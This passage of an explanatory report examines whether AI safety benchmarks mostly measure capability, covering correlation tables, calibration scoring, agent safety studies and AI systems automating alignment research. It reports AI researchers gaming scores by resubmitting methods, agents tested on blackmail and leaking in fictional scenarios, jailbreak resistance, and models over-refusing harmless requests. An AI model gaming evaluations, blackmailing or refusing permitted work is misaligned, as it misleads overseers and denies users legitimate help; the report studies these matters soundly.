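This single number accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. The researchers ranked the models by this number, and separately by the computing power used to train them, then compared each ranking with the models' ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and minus 100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

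| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
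| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to get harmful answers | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

On all the safety tests, higher scores mean safer models. For comparison, the average correlation between capability tests is 67.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely track capability.

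The choice of formula alone can cause this. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, should be low for a good model. In a simple case where a model always claims confidence $c$ and is right with frequency $p$, it equals

$$(p-c)^2+p(1-p).$$

On the Brier score, where lower is better, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.24. An overconfident model that claims 99 per cent confidence but is right 90 per cent of the time scores better, at 0.098. This can happen because only one term of the score measures calibration. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy in language models, while a measure based on the calibration term alone had a 20.1 per cent correlation.

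These correlations show whether more capable models tend to score higher or lower on a test, but not whether research that improves the score also makes models more capable. They are more useful for judging what would happen without the research. If larger models will get better at avoiding misconceptions anyway, research on that problem brings protection forward very little. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't improve in the same way, so work on it can add more. In the last column, more computing power is associated with more knowledge useful for weapons but not with better resistance to jailbreaks, which also gives Tomasik some support.

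### What later studies found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and more tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same kind, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. In one bias test, the model is told that Maria and John went to the gym and asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may miss it because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

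Refusing harmful requests was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer can therefore raise a model's score for refusing harmful requests without making it more capable, but may only have made it more cautious about everything.

For AI agents, the relationship between safety and capability is less stable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used two exams to measure what models know. Knowledge correlated at +0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models but only −0.16 among 40, though the difference may be due to chance. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety by developer. This suggests that developers can influence safety separately from capability, although the study doesn't establish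 the cause.

Wang and colleagues also found a test that a useless model could do well on. In the test, models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores $2\times0.527/1.527$, or 0.69, on the test's main measure, which is higher than five of the 21 real models.

More encouragingly, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training agents specifically for safety made them much less vulnerable than general improvements in capability would predict.

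It is less clear whether safety is one property or many. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) re-examined the tests in "Safetywashing" that don't correlate with capability and found that many of them barely correlate with one another either, except for the three on jailbreaks. By contrast, Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 realistic scenarios and found that models that did well in one category, such as honesty, tended to do well in the others. But the same AI model judged all the answers, and Desai and colleagues found that tests scored by AI judges resemble one another partly because of the scoring. Petrova and Burden also cite results from MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, in which honesty didn't correlate with capability.

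In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people who build safety tests often didn't know whether anyone was using their tests as intended, or at all. A new test widens the gap only if developers use it to change their models.

### When AI does the safety research

AI can already do some safety research with little help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five AI researchers, all running Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce one kind of bad behaviour at a time. The ten kinds included deception, flattery, leaking private information and giving in to jailbreaks. Each AI researcher read earlier work, proposed a method and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. It then saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

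Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed. A model that goes from 60 to 70 per cent on a test has closed a quarter of the gap. They combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They banned copying from stronger models and rejected any method that clearly reduced general capability.

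The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further trials kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The AI teams beat the best human proposal in every case, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea didn't help the AI researchers.

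Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The AI result is also the best of about 150 attempts. If random error had a standard deviation of two points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about five points above average by chance. The AI researchers cheated in 2.4 per cent of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Two of the three authors worked with Anthropic, which makes Claude.

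In a later trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The data raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, while the version Anthropic released after its full safety training scored 72 per cent. The score covers only the ten failures in the study.

Whether automation favours protection depends on how easily AI researchers can check their work. A capability test shows within minutes whether a model gets the right answer. Some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and others have no test yet. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. In their set-up, they rejected methods that reduced capability but not methods that increased it, so it doesn't rule out spillover into capability.

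Even a small difference in how much work AI can take over has a large effect. If AI does a fraction $f$ of a project $s$ times as fast as people, and people do the rest at the old pace, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Suppose that without automation, safety research would produce protection in ten years and capability research would produce the danger in twelve. AI then does the work it can automate ten times as fast. If it can automate 90 per cent of capability research but only 60 per cent of safety research, the danger arrives after 2.3 years and protection after 4.6, so protection comes more than two years too late instead of two years early. If AI could automate 90 per cent of both, protection would still come first, by about four and a half months.

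These numbers are invented, but they suggest where people can contribute most. Once a failure has a good test, AI systems can work on it cheaply. In the study, they cost about \$4 an hour, against \$150 for a person. People are more useful for finding failures that nobody has a test for and for making sure that new tests don't simply measure capability. Companies can also influence the balance between safety and capability research by choosing what their models work on. Anthropic's trial rule gives safety research a short head start by keeping a new model out of capability research for 14 days.

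The table gives the likely effect of speeding up each subfield on the lead that protection has over danger.

| Subfield | Likely direction | Strength of evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Probably harmful | Weak: mostly argument, with some correlations | Whether chips or methods limit AI's progress |
| General machine learning capability | Probably harmful | Moderate on misuse, weak on existential risk | Whether defenders benefit before attackers do |
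| AI safety: human feedback training | Unclear, and now small | Weak: nobody can observe what would have happened without it | How soon companies would have adopted it anyway |
| AI safety: failures that capability doesn't fix | Probably helpful | Moderate on tests, weak on powerful future systems | Whether success on tests carries over to real use |
| AI safety: interpretability and accountability | Probably helpful | Weak: mainly expert judgement | Whether companies use the results for control or for faster development |
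| Security: finding flaws | Mixed | Moderate: models and experience point both ways | Who finds and uses the flaws first |
| Security: repair and preventing theft | Helpful | Moderate | Whether repairs reach the weakest organisations |
| Formal verification | Helpful | Moderate for small programs, weak for AI itself | Cost, missing specifications and use in training AI |
| Cryptography | Mixed, perhaps slightly helpful | Weak | Whether governments use it to check agreements on AI |
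| Human-computer interaction | Mixed, perhaps helpful | Weak: mainly one researcher's judgement | Whether it helps people supervise AI or helps AI manipulate them |
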